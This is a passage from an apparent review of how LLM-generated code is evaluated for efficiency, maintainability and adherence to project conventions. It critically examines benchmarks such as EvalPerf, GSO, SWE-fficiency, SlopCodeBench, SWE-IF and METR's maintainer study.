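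DPS avoids a problem with averaging speedups. Liu and colleagues describe a model A whose programs are half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks but 100 times as fast on one. A's average speedup over B is (99 × 0.5 + 100)/100, or about 1.5, although A is slower on almost every task. DPS limits the influence of each task, but a slow program can still score highly when most of the reference solutions are slow. If 80% of them are in the slowest group, a candidate that barely beats the slowest solution scores 80%.

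GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90% on EvalPerf, while its correct programs averaged 0.59 on ENAMEL. The benchmarks use different tasks, but part of the gap surely arises because EvalPerf compares it with other models and ENAMEL compares it with an expert. An expert's solution isn't always the fastest either. In *EffiBench-X* (2025), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the expert's time on over 20% of tasks, and a score capped at the expert's time would not show this. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) covers data science code, where speed often depends on choosing the right library function, and compares each candidate with both several models' solutions and one that a person has checked.

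### Noise and weak tests

The same program takes a different amount of time on each run because other processes compete for the processor and memory. Suppose one program is 10% faster than another, and running times vary by 10% from run to run, with independent, bell-shaped errors. If each program is run once, the faster one would appear slower in about a quarter of comparisons. If each is run 30 times and the times are averaged, this would happen in less than one in a thousand comparisons.

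Yang and colleagues therefore count the instructions that the processor executes, which vary less from run to run. EvalPerf does the same, and GPT-4 Turbo's score stayed between 89.9% and 90.7% on four different computers. *COFFE* (2025) also uses instruction counts, arguing that running time is the number of instructions times the clock cycles per instruction times the length of a cycle, and that only the number of instructions depends on the program. But the program also affects the cycles per instruction, because jumping around in memory makes the processor wait. Splitting work across several processors also saves time without reducing the number of instructions. Kadam found that techniques for making generated code more efficient reduced running time without improving instruction counts in about half the cases. Instruction counts are a good way to compare algorithms, but a user who cares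 about waiting time still needs repeated timings.

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked whether four benchmarks, including those just described, can detect a faster program. They took 1,538 tasks that each had an ordinary solution and a supposedly fast one, and ran each program 30 times on the benchmark's own tests. The supposedly fast solution was significantly faster for only 94 tasks (6.11%).

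That figure makes the benchmarks look worse than they are. EffiBench supplied 1,000 of the tasks, and Le and colleagues report that the "fast" solutions to these came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the ordinary ones were highly rated human solutions. There was little reason to expect GPT-3.5's solutions to be faster. But even if all 94 successes came from the other 538 tasks, the success rate on those tasks would be only 17%.

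Le and colleagues examined 308 of the failures by hand. In 99, the fast solution contained no real improvement. One from Mercury only reordered some conditions. In the other 209, the change should have saved time, but the tests didn't exercise it enough. When GPT-4o wrote more demanding tests, 25% of 1,345 tasks that had shown no difference now showed a significant one. Repeated timing therefore can't make up for benchmark inputs that are too easy.

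### Speeding up whole projects

Newer benchmarks give an agent an entire codebase and a workload, a piece of code that runs too slowly. The agent must write a patch that speeds up the workload without breaking the project's tests. Each task comes from a change the original developers made, and their patch serves as the reference. For the workload, GSO uses performance tests generated for each task, SWE-fficiency uses scripts written to exercise the slow code, and SWE-Perf uses the project's existing unit tests.

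Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the developers' patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. They then checked whether each patch still met the benchmark's rule for including its task. GSO, for example, normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Rule met in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
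|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf has the most serious problem, because its typical official patch saves almost no time on the unit tests, which leaves little to measure. Its timings were slightly steadier than those of the other two. GSO's 39 is less alarming than it looks, because a single test below the threshold in a single run disqualifies a task, and 91 of the patches made the code faster in every run.

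The scoring rules also differ. GSO counts the share of tasks for which an agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the developers' patch. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It divides the agent's speedup by the developers' speedup to get a ratio SR for each task, then takes the harmonic mean over all N tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\ 0.001)}$$

A patch that fails counts as no edit, so its SR is very low if the developers achieved a large speedup. Suppose an agent matches the developers on 497 of the 498 tasks but fails the one on which they made the code 1,000 times faster. Its score is 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33, whereas under GSO's rule it would be 99.8%.

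Chen and colleagues compared eight models that had results on both benchmarks as of April 30, 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but the table still shows how much the scores depend on the formula. The fourth column uses 0.5 instead of 0.001 as the lowest possible SR.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, lowest SR 0.5 | Median SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 |
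| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 |

GPT-5 ranks second of the eight models on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO. On a typical SWE-fficiency task, all five models in the table match or nearly match the developers' speedup. Their official scores are low because each model's ten worst tasks account for 58–83% of the weight. One task with an SR of 0.00134 accounts for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's total weight, and without it the score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34. Such a heavy penalty makes sense for someone who can't tolerate any very slow operation, but for most purposes the median and the share of tasks where a model reaches the developers' speedup are more informative.

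GSO scores rose from 6.9% for GPT-5 to 27.5% for GPT-5.2. Kadam found no such trend across current models, so the trend probably depends on the tasks and measures used.

Chen and colleagues also pooled ten systems' patches for the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had met their rules in every run. For 384 of these tasks, at least one patch matched or beat the developers' speed. On the other 66, resemblance to the developers' solution was again a poor guide to how fast the best patches were. Half of the 32 patches that used the same general kind of optimization as the developers failed to reach 90% of the developers' speedup, while 11 of the 32 that used a different kind reached it.

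These benchmarks also leave out much of the work because they give the agent the slow workload. An engineer usually has to find out which part of a large system is slow before fixing it.

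## How can maintainability be scored?

Maintainability is how easily people other than the author can understand a program and change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the ISO 25010 definition, which covers changes that correct a program, improve it or adapt it to new requirements. A score can describe the program's text, such as its length or number of branches. It can also measure the time and money a later change takes, or the bugs it introduces. The text is much easier to measure, but people care about the effort and bugs involved in later changes, which measures of the text may not predict.

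For example, the reference palindrome checker has a loop with a condition inside it, while Candidate B is a single line, so B looks simpler. If the user wants the function to ignore case, either program needs one extra line. But if the user wants the position of the first mismatch, the loop needs only `return i` in place of `return False`, while B needs a rewrite. Maintainability therefore depends partly on which change comes next, which nobody can tell from the code alone.

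### Measuring the text

The oldest common measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. It equals the number of places where the program can branch, plus one. The palindrome loop has a `for` and an `if`, so it scores 3, while B has no branches and scores 1. Candidate A also scores 3, even though it uses the wrong operator, and a function that does nothing scores 1.

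Nesting depth is the largest number of branches inside one another. Cognitive complexity combines both ideas by counting nested branches more heavily. The maintainability index adds the program's size. A common version is

$$\text{MI} = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L$$

where G is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators, names and values in the code. Higher is better, and most tools rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Size dominates this formula. Doubling the number of lines costs 11.2 points before rescaling, as much as 49 extra branches.

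Other measures count specific faults. Duplication is the share of lines that repeat code elsewhere, which matters because a programmer who fixes one copy has to find and fix the others. A code smell is working code that developers would rather restructure, such as a very long function. A linter checks code against a list of general rules and prints a warning for each violation, such as an unused variable. All these measures take little effort because a tool can compute them without tests and without running the code.

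### What the tools find in generated code

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) applied three tools to 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The tools were Pylint, a linter; Radon, which computes complexity, the maintainability index and line counts; and SonarQube, which reports maintainability, reliability and security issues.

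The models differed most in structure and maintainability, and less in reliability. There were almost no security issues, as expected in contest programs, which rarely handle files, passwords or databases. The table shows averages for five of the models, counting only correct solutions to easy problems.

| Model | Lines of code | Comment lines | Maintainability index | Pylint findings per 100 lines |
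|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 89 | 58 |
| o3 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 82 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 | 11.9 | 81 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 65 | 50 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 12.2 | 0.0 | 65 | 131 |

The tools rank different models first for maintainability. Claude Opus 4 scores best on the maintainability index, while DeepSeek-R1 has the fewest Pylint findings. The index gives DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron the same score, although Nemotron's code has more than twice as many Pylint findings.

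Comments probably explain much of the gap in the index. Radon's version of the formula adds points for comments, and the two models that write almost none score 16 to 24 points below the other three. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 write programs of nearly the same length and complexity, yet their scores are 17 points apart. Comments can help a reader, but the formula adds points for them regardless of their content.

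Length also affects the comparison between easy and hard problems. Qwen3-235B's correct programs have 5.2 Pylint findings each on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the programs for hard problems are much longer, and the number of findings per 100 lines falls from 46 to 34. The total is still useful alongside the rate, because a maintainer has to deal with every finding in a program.

The relation between quality and correctness was mixed. Models that solved more problems tended to write longer and more complex code. Across all models, programs that passed the tests were also longer than those that failed, yet had a better maintainability index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues. Huang and colleagues suggest that some failed programs are short because they are incomplete. That may be true of weaker models, but their tables show that for eight of ten organizations' best models,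 correct solutions to hard problems were shorter than the model's average attempt. The relation also depends on the tasks. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 models on HumanEval, better models more consistently wrote cleaner code.

### Are correctness and structure independent?

*Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) makes the stronger claim that correctness and quality are "empirically orthogonal", meaning unrelated. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 each wrote C# solutions to 85 HumanEval tasks. For each of the 340 solutions, the researchers computed the share of tests passed and a quality score that averages five measures, including complexity, nesting and naming style. The correlation between the two was 0.075.

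The data can't support such a broad conclusion, because only 16 of the 340 solutions failed any test. Suppose failing solutions scored half a standard deviation lower on quality than passing ones, a substantial difference. With so few failures, the correlation would still be only about 0.11, compared with 0.24 if passes and failures were equal in number. Allowing only for sampling error, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.18, so the study can't rule out a difference of that size.

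The results also depend heavily on a few programs. GPT-4's six failures averaged 22 out of 100 for quality, and its successes averaged 40. Gemini's two failures averaged 44, which was higher than its overall average. Correctness is one of the five parts of the quality score, so the study doesn't cleanly test whether quality and correctness are related. Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the analysis with correctness removed from the score.

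The study does show that the pass rate is a poor guide to structure when nearly all the code passes its tests. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 96% and 98% of the tests on average, but GPT-4's code had more than twice the cyclomatic complexity (5.2 compared with 2.5). It also found that different models' complexity scores for the same task correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. Some tasks need more branches than others, so comparing the complexity of two models' code is fair only if both solved the same tasks.

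### Do these measures predict anything?

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest test of whether static analyzers report more defects in more complex functions. The researchers collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C, and had three models each write their own version of every function from its description.

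At first it seemed so. But longer functions have more branches and also more places for something to go wrong, so the researchers adjusted for length, which roughly means comparing functions of the same size. These are the correlations with the number of reported defects for human-written Java:

| Measure | Before adjusting for length | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.49 | 0.13 |
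| Nesting depth | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The number of lines alone had a correlation of 0.55, higher than that of any more elaborate measure. For security findings, no measure's adjusted correlation exceeded 0.21 in any language, whether people or models had written the code.

The outcome in this study is the number of analyzer warnings, not the effort of changing the code. Some warnings are themselves about complexity, and the most common one in the human-written Java code was that a function's cyclomatic complexity was too high. This overlap should raise the correlations, which makes the small adjusted values more striking. Warnings are also a doubtful measure of harm. Nearly half of those in the human-written Python code came from a single rule against using parts of an object marked as internal, and experienced developers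 often break that rule on purpose.

Differences in code size can make comparisons between people and models misleading. In the same data, the models' functions had about half as many lines and half the complexity of the human ones. They tended to score better on the maintainability index, which Improta and colleagues attribute to their shortness rather than to better engineering.

Complexity measures are still somewhat useful. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they found it. The results were mixed on whether people understood the code correctly.

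Readability models are built to predict people's opinions directly. Researchers collect ratings of short pieces of code, often from students, and use them to train a classifier that labels new code as readable or unreadable. On human-written code, such models agreed with the raters 80–85% of the time. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* tested four of them on 120 Java programs that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote and 390 programmers rated. The best model's correlation with the majority opinion was 0.325, and the other three models' correlations were within 0.04 of zero. One of those three labeled all but two programs readable.

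The programmers barely agreed with one another either, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the researchers dropped 11 programs without a clear majority, 93 of the remaining 109 counted as readable, so a model that approved everything would have been right 85% of the time. The test could therefore barely distinguish a good model from a bad one, but it also gives no reason to trust any of the four. Model judges, covered earlier, also match human readability ratings only loosely.

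### Having an agent change the code

A more direct test is to change the code and see what happens. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this by having coding agents repeatedly extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests, and the requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

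In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by syntactic structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

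The benchmark scores correctness and two properties of the text. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity CC and its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}\qquad\qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

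Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 3, 5 and 19 and lengths of 16, 25 and 100 lines. Their masses are 12, 25 and 190, so erosion is 190/227, or 0.84. Splitting the largest function into two, each with a complexity of 10, would lower erosion to zero, even if a reader found the new functions no easier to follow.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. The table shows results for six of the 15 models. The second column counts checkpoints where the program passed every test, including tests from earlier checkpoints, and the third excludes those earlier tests.

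| Model | All tests passed | New tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 | $0.34 |

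No model solved any problem from start to finish. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept expanding a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a separate function. Newer models may do better, since Kadam found that more capable models write more maintainable code.

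Orlanski and colleagues also computed these measures for 473 open-source Python projects, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. These are about half the agents' averages of 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this comparison is weak because the steps are so different. A checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while two sampled versions of an established project may differ by one line or by years of work.

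When the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The code still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next, though GPT-5.4's improved. The share of checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of 11 checkpoints. This drop may overstate the harm, because the figures without the instructions come from each model's best run.

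There is little evidence so far that code with a high erosion score is harder to extend. In the paper's appendix, erosion at one checkpoint has a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next and 0.167 with its cost. For the number of lines, the correlations are −0.212 and 0.502. As in Improta and colleagues' study, size predicts more than the measure designed to improve on it. This may be partly because harder problems need longer programs.

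The pass rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of maintainability. They fall at later checkpoints partly because the code has become harder to work with, but the later requirements may also be harder, and one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. A cleaner experiment gives the same agent the same follow-up task twice, starting once from a person's solution and once from an agent's, both of which pass the original tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) does this with a method called CodeThread. The follow-up task failed more often on the agent's code, with success rates differing by up to 13.1%.

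The clearest predictors of these failures were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors, which would hardly change a complexity count. But some of these differences may be bugs that the original tests missed, in which case the experiment partly measures correctness.

Two other benchmarks use later changes. SWE-CI, as Kadam describes it, infers maintainability from changes in correctness over a real project's commit history, the record of its successive versions. However, Orlanski and colleagues point out that the agent starts from code that people designed, so it doesn't face the consequences of its own early decisions, and that models may have seen these public projects in training. MaintainBench tests generated code after a change in the requirements. Kadam reports that systems of several cooperating agents wrote code that had a high maintainability index but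 became less correct after such a change. The index and cyclomatic complexity also moved in opposite directions, so the choice of static measure could reverse a conclusion about which code was better.

Agent experiments are affordable. One pass through SlopCodeBench cost $296 with GPT-5.5 and $621 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the result depends on the agent as well as the code, and a stronger agent might easily change code that a weaker one can't.

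### When people inherit the code

Borg and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

Those who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The experiment therefore showed no sign that AI assistance made code harder to extend, but a slowdown of around a fifth remains possible. Differences between people and their circumstances far outweighed any effect of the code. For example, participants who took breaks needed an estimated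 2.7 times as long as those who worked in one session.

The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either. Borg and colleagues measured it with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that deducts points for more than 25 kinds of code smell. The lead author works for the company that sells CodeHealth. One participant in the first phase used AI as much as possible and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library. The median with AI was 123 lines. That participant's solution had the second-highest CodeHealth of the phase, because the score is an average over files and doesn't count the burden of maintaining so many more lines.

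Experiments like this are hard to run. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, only a third submitted a valid solution, and they may differ from those who gave up. The assistants mostly completed code and answered questions. Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent, so the result may not apply to code that agents write today.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tests agents, but it has people extend their own code, written with or without an agent. Agent users did better at this, but the advantage reversed after the researchers accounted for each person's performance on the first task. This suggests that agent users started from more complete programs but understood them less well. They understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code, which is some evidence that simplicity in the text matters to readers.

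For now, people do most of the maintenance on code written by agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that humans made 87.7% of the later commits that modified such code. The agents' share depends on what one counts. Among changes proposed within 30 days, agents made 25.5% of those to code by the agent Devin and 13.3% of those to code written under human supervision. An experiment in which only agents change the code therefore leaves out the people who do most of the maintenance.

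## How can adherence to a project's conventions be scored?

Conventions are choices that a project's maintainers want every contributor to make the same way. The palindrome checker could be called `is_palindrome` or `isPalindrome`, and neither name is better in general, but a project that uses one style throughout will want the new function to match. Tools can check some conventions, while others take knowledge of the project:

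| Convention | Example | What a tool can check | What takes knowledge of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Lines have at most 88 characters | All of it | Nothing |
| Naming | Function names use snake case, as in `load_user` | Capitals and underscores | Whether the usual verb is "load" or "fetch" |
| Existing helpers | New code calls the project's own date parser | Near-exact copies of existing code | Whether a suitable helper exists |
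| Error handling | Functions raise the project's own error type | A ban on catching every error | Which failures users should see |
| Scope | A bug fix leaves unrelated files alone | Which files changed | Which changes the fix needed |

Conventions are specific to a repository, unlike complexity and code smells, which mean the same thing in any project. Maintainers write some of them down in contribution guides, tool settings and, increasingly, instruction files for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about code conventions in 74.4% of projects' instruction files, more than on any other subject. But the median project's instructions are only 818 words long, which can't cover everything its maintainers care about. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore also counts conventions that are evident only from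 the existing code.

A reference solution captures these conventions only incidentally, because it mixes choices the project requires with choices its author happened to make. Suppose the reference calls the project's date parser, as the convention requires, and stores the result in a variable named `d`. A candidate that calls the parser but names the variable `day` still follows the convention, while one that uses the name `d` but parses the date by hand breaks it. A similarity metric can't distinguish the required parser call from the arbitrary variable name.

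### Comparing new code with the code around it

Similarity to the rest of the project is a fairer measure here than similarity to one reference, because consistency is part of the goal. The usual method trains a small language model on the project's existing code and computes the cross-entropy of the new code, which is how surprising its tokens are on average:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

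Here n is the number of tokens and p is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it. A low value means the new code follows familiar patterns. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021) used this measure on changes to OpenStack, a collection of cloud software. In the paper's example, a variable called `key` became `list_method` over 50 revisions. If earlier accepted changes consistently used `list_method`, the new name counts as conforming.

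A broken convention, like a bug, can have little effect on the average surprise per token. If a project almost always uses a different error type, the model might give the candidate's choice a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprise. Over 60 tokens, that adds only 0.1 bits to the average. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) instead describes a tool that judges names and formatting separately. To test it, the researchers took 500 methods from real projects, changed one name or one piece of spacing in about two thirds of them, and checked whether the tool rejected the altered ones.

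Predictable code is also somewhat more likely to be correct. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that buggy code in ten Java projects tended to be less predictable than other code. Inspecting the least predictable lines first found about as many bugs for the same inspection effort as some well-known bug-finding tools. Predictability may be less useful for finding bugs in generated code, since language models tend to generate probable tokens whether or not the program works.

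Similarity to existing code can also reward the wrong choice. Copying the body of a helper function into a new file produces code that closely matches the original, but the convention is to call the helper. When a project is replacing an old pattern, most of the surrounding code still uses it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) studied which of several working implementations agents choose when they extend existing code, and found that they follow a project's priorities when these are explicit. A metric based only on the existing code would penalize an agent for following an explicit priority to use the new pattern.

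### Rules that a tool can check

A formatter rewrites code into a fixed layout, while a linter reports rule violations. Both read a settings file in the repository, so they can apply that project's rules. Formatting is the least important convention to score, because a formatter corrects it in seconds. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) concedes this point but argues that formatting rules still test whether a model follows instructions.

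Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, RACE, adds style requirements to ordinary coding tasks, such as snake case or camel case, lines of at most 60, 70 or 79 characters, or a comment on each function. Scripts then check the program's text and syntax tree. Python programmers normally use snake case, so a model that uses it when asked might have done so anyway. Requests for camel case are a better test of whether a model follows the instruction, and most of the models did badly on them. Several, including CodeLlama and WizardCoder, complied less than 30% of the time. When five requirements were combined, the share of programs that were correct and met all five fell to nearly zero for almost every model.

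Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, made a larger set of such checks. They started from more than 800 rules in Ruff, a Python linter, and ended up with 30 instructions about style, logic, documentation, error handling and libraries. Ruff checks 27 of them. One reads "Write code ensuring all lines are no longer than 79 characters", and its check amounts to this command:

```
ruff check - --select E501 --line-length 79 --no-fix --force-exclude
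```

The dash makes Ruff read the program from standard input, and E501 is the rule about line length. The candidate passes if Ruff finds no violation, so a program with even one 80-character line fails. Candidate A, the palindrome checker with the wrong operator, passes this check.

A language model picked five relevant instructions for each of 2,195 tasks from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The table shows results on the BigCodeBench tasks when the tested model got all five instructions at once. The middle columns give the share of individual instructions followed, and the last column gives the share of tasks on which the tested model followed all five.

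| Model | Documentation | Logic | Style | Error handling | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 79% | 89% | 83% | 99% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 94% | 74% | 100% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 84% | 90% | 99% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 78% | 71% | 84% | 98% | 30% |

The figures in the last column are low mostly because the success rates for individual instructions multiply. Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of individual instructions, and 0.856⁵ is 0.46, almost exactly its score for following all five. Zhong and colleagues also excluded easy rules, those that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. The scores therefore understate how well these models follow ordinary style rules, and newer models probably do better.

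The instructions also made programs less likely to work, although none of them required different behavior. With five instructions at once, the average pass rate on the BigCodeBench tasks fell by 5.8% of its original value. Giving the instructions one at a time, with a revision after each, improved compliance but increased the drop to 9.3%. A small part of this may be false failures, because one instruction requires replacing Python's `open` function with a newer equivalent, and Zhong and colleagues warn that this can break tests that substitute a fake version of `open`.

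To see whether people care about these instructions, Zhong and colleagues compared models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. A weighted average of the pass rate and instruction following correlated better with the ratings than either did alone. But they chose the weight that gave the highest correlation, so the average could not have done worse than either score alone. The best weight for instruction following was 40% under one type of correlation and 70% under another, so the study doesn't establish how much style matters to users.

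Other rules can be checked only by a person or a language model reading the code. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) attaches an average of seven constraints to each of 1,000 Python tasks and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a program meets them. GPT-4o met 92% of the constraints on an average task, but met all of them on only 66% of tasks. The best model, o3-mini, met all of them on 84%. Many of the constraints are not conventions. For example, rounding a result to two decimal places is part of what the program must do, and a test could check it. GPT-4o-mini also wrote many of the constraints it later judged. When it rated how clear and relevant the constraints were, it agreed with human developers about 85% of the time.

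A clean linter report is a poor predictor of whether maintainers will accept a change. *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) examined 36,000 pull requests, or proposed changes, to 28 Java projects and found that the 4.7 million quality and style issues in them had no effect on acceptance. Maintainers may not care about many general rules.

### Obedience and unprompted behavior

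RACE, SWE-IF and CIFE all state the rule in the prompt, so they measure whether a model follows explicit instructions. A maintainer also wants to know whether the model would follow a convention that the prompt doesn't mention. A model could score perfectly on SWE-IF and still write code that uses none of a repository's helper functions.

Removing the instruction and running the same check would not solve this. An 85-character line is a fault only in a project with a lower limit, and most SWE-IF tasks don't belong to a project. The test has to use a repository where the model can discover the rule. *OctoBench* (2026) partly meets this need by checking whether agents follow instructions they find in real repositories, with a yes-or-no answer for each rule. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* goes further, with 121 tasks that include automated checks for the repository's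 norms, which an agent has to respect even if the task description doesn't mention them.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites two studies that give some evidence of what agents do by default. In one, agents' pull requests needed substantial revision to meet project conventions. In the other, 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks (stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other commits. More mocks are not necessarily worse, but a project that avoids them would have to state that convention.

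### METR's study of maintainers

The most direct way to find out whether code meets a project's standards is to ask the project's maintainers. For a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis included only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, about 265 according to the counts for each model.

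The maintainers reviewed on GitHub as they normally would and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it, though they could sometimes have guessed. They had no linter or tests to run, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them not to penalize a patch for lacking new tests.

Reviewers can also disagree about what good code is, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which is further evidence against treating one reference solution as the standard. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%.

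Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. It follows from these two gaps that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

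METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the merged patches, which would inflate the baseline and therefore the gap. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the project's standards can't be separated from that person's.

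The maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Rejections for the first two reasons are false passes by the tests. The third covers verbose code as well as code that ignores the project's standards, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from conventions alone. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches rejected for faulty function than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

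METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and METR expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current agents. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

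### Grading repository fit with a rubric

Maintainers' time is scarce, so a model judge with a rubric is an appealing substitute. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge in a benchmark published in November. The benchmark's tasks come from recorded conversations in which developers directed coding agents. Of these tasks, 242 are from 61 public repositories and 56 are from one company's private repository.

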